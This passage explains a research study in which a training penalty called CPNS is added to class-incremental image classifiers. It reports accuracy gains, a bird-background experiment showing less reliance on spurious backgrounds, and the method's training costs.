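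They added CPNS to four existing methods that expand the model in this way and tested them on seven image datasets. Final accuracy rose in all 36 comparisons, by 0.65 to 2.42 points on standard datasets and often by more on sets of similar classes. For example, the accuracy of a method called DER on 200 bird species rose from 52.9% to 56.9%. The scores are averages over five runs, and the tables don't show the variation between runs, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

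Zhang and colleagues also trained DER with CaSN. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, final accuracy rose from 64.35% to 65.12%, compared with 66.53% for CPNS. On the bird images, CaSN reached 53.6%.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues directly tested a spurious feature, the background. They cut out the birds and gave each species a usual background of forest, grassland or water, which appeared in 90% of its training images. They then tested the same birds on usual and unusual backgrounds.

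| Method | Usual background | Unusual background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 57.5% | 48.6% | 8.9 points |
| DER with CPNS | 59.2% | 53.5% | 5.7 points |
| BitFea | 58.4% | 51.5% | 6.9 points |
| BitFea with CPNS | 60.1% | 55.5% | 4.6 points |

CPNS reduced reliance on backgrounds by about a third. The penalty itself doesn't distinguish birds from backgrounds, so a feature for water would satisfy it if replacing water with forest changed the predicted species.

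A better explanation is that CPNS makes the network learn more cues of every kind. Zhang and colleagues show that in ordinary training, the incentive to learn more cues shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident of the right label. The CPNS penalty stays high as long as the changed features still give that label, however confident the model is. Extra cues from the bird can then outweigh a misleading background. This explanation is supported by another of their tests, in which they hid the five parts of each bird that mattered most to the model. DER's accuracy fell to 17.7% without CPNS but only to 26.2% with it.

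The additional penalty increased DER's training time on CIFAR-100 from 3.2 to about 4.1 hours, and the comparison between old and new classes requires stored examples of the old ones. Applying only that comparison from the start lowered DER's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.4% to 75.0%, whereas the full method, which introduces it after 100 rounds of training, raised the average to 77.1%.
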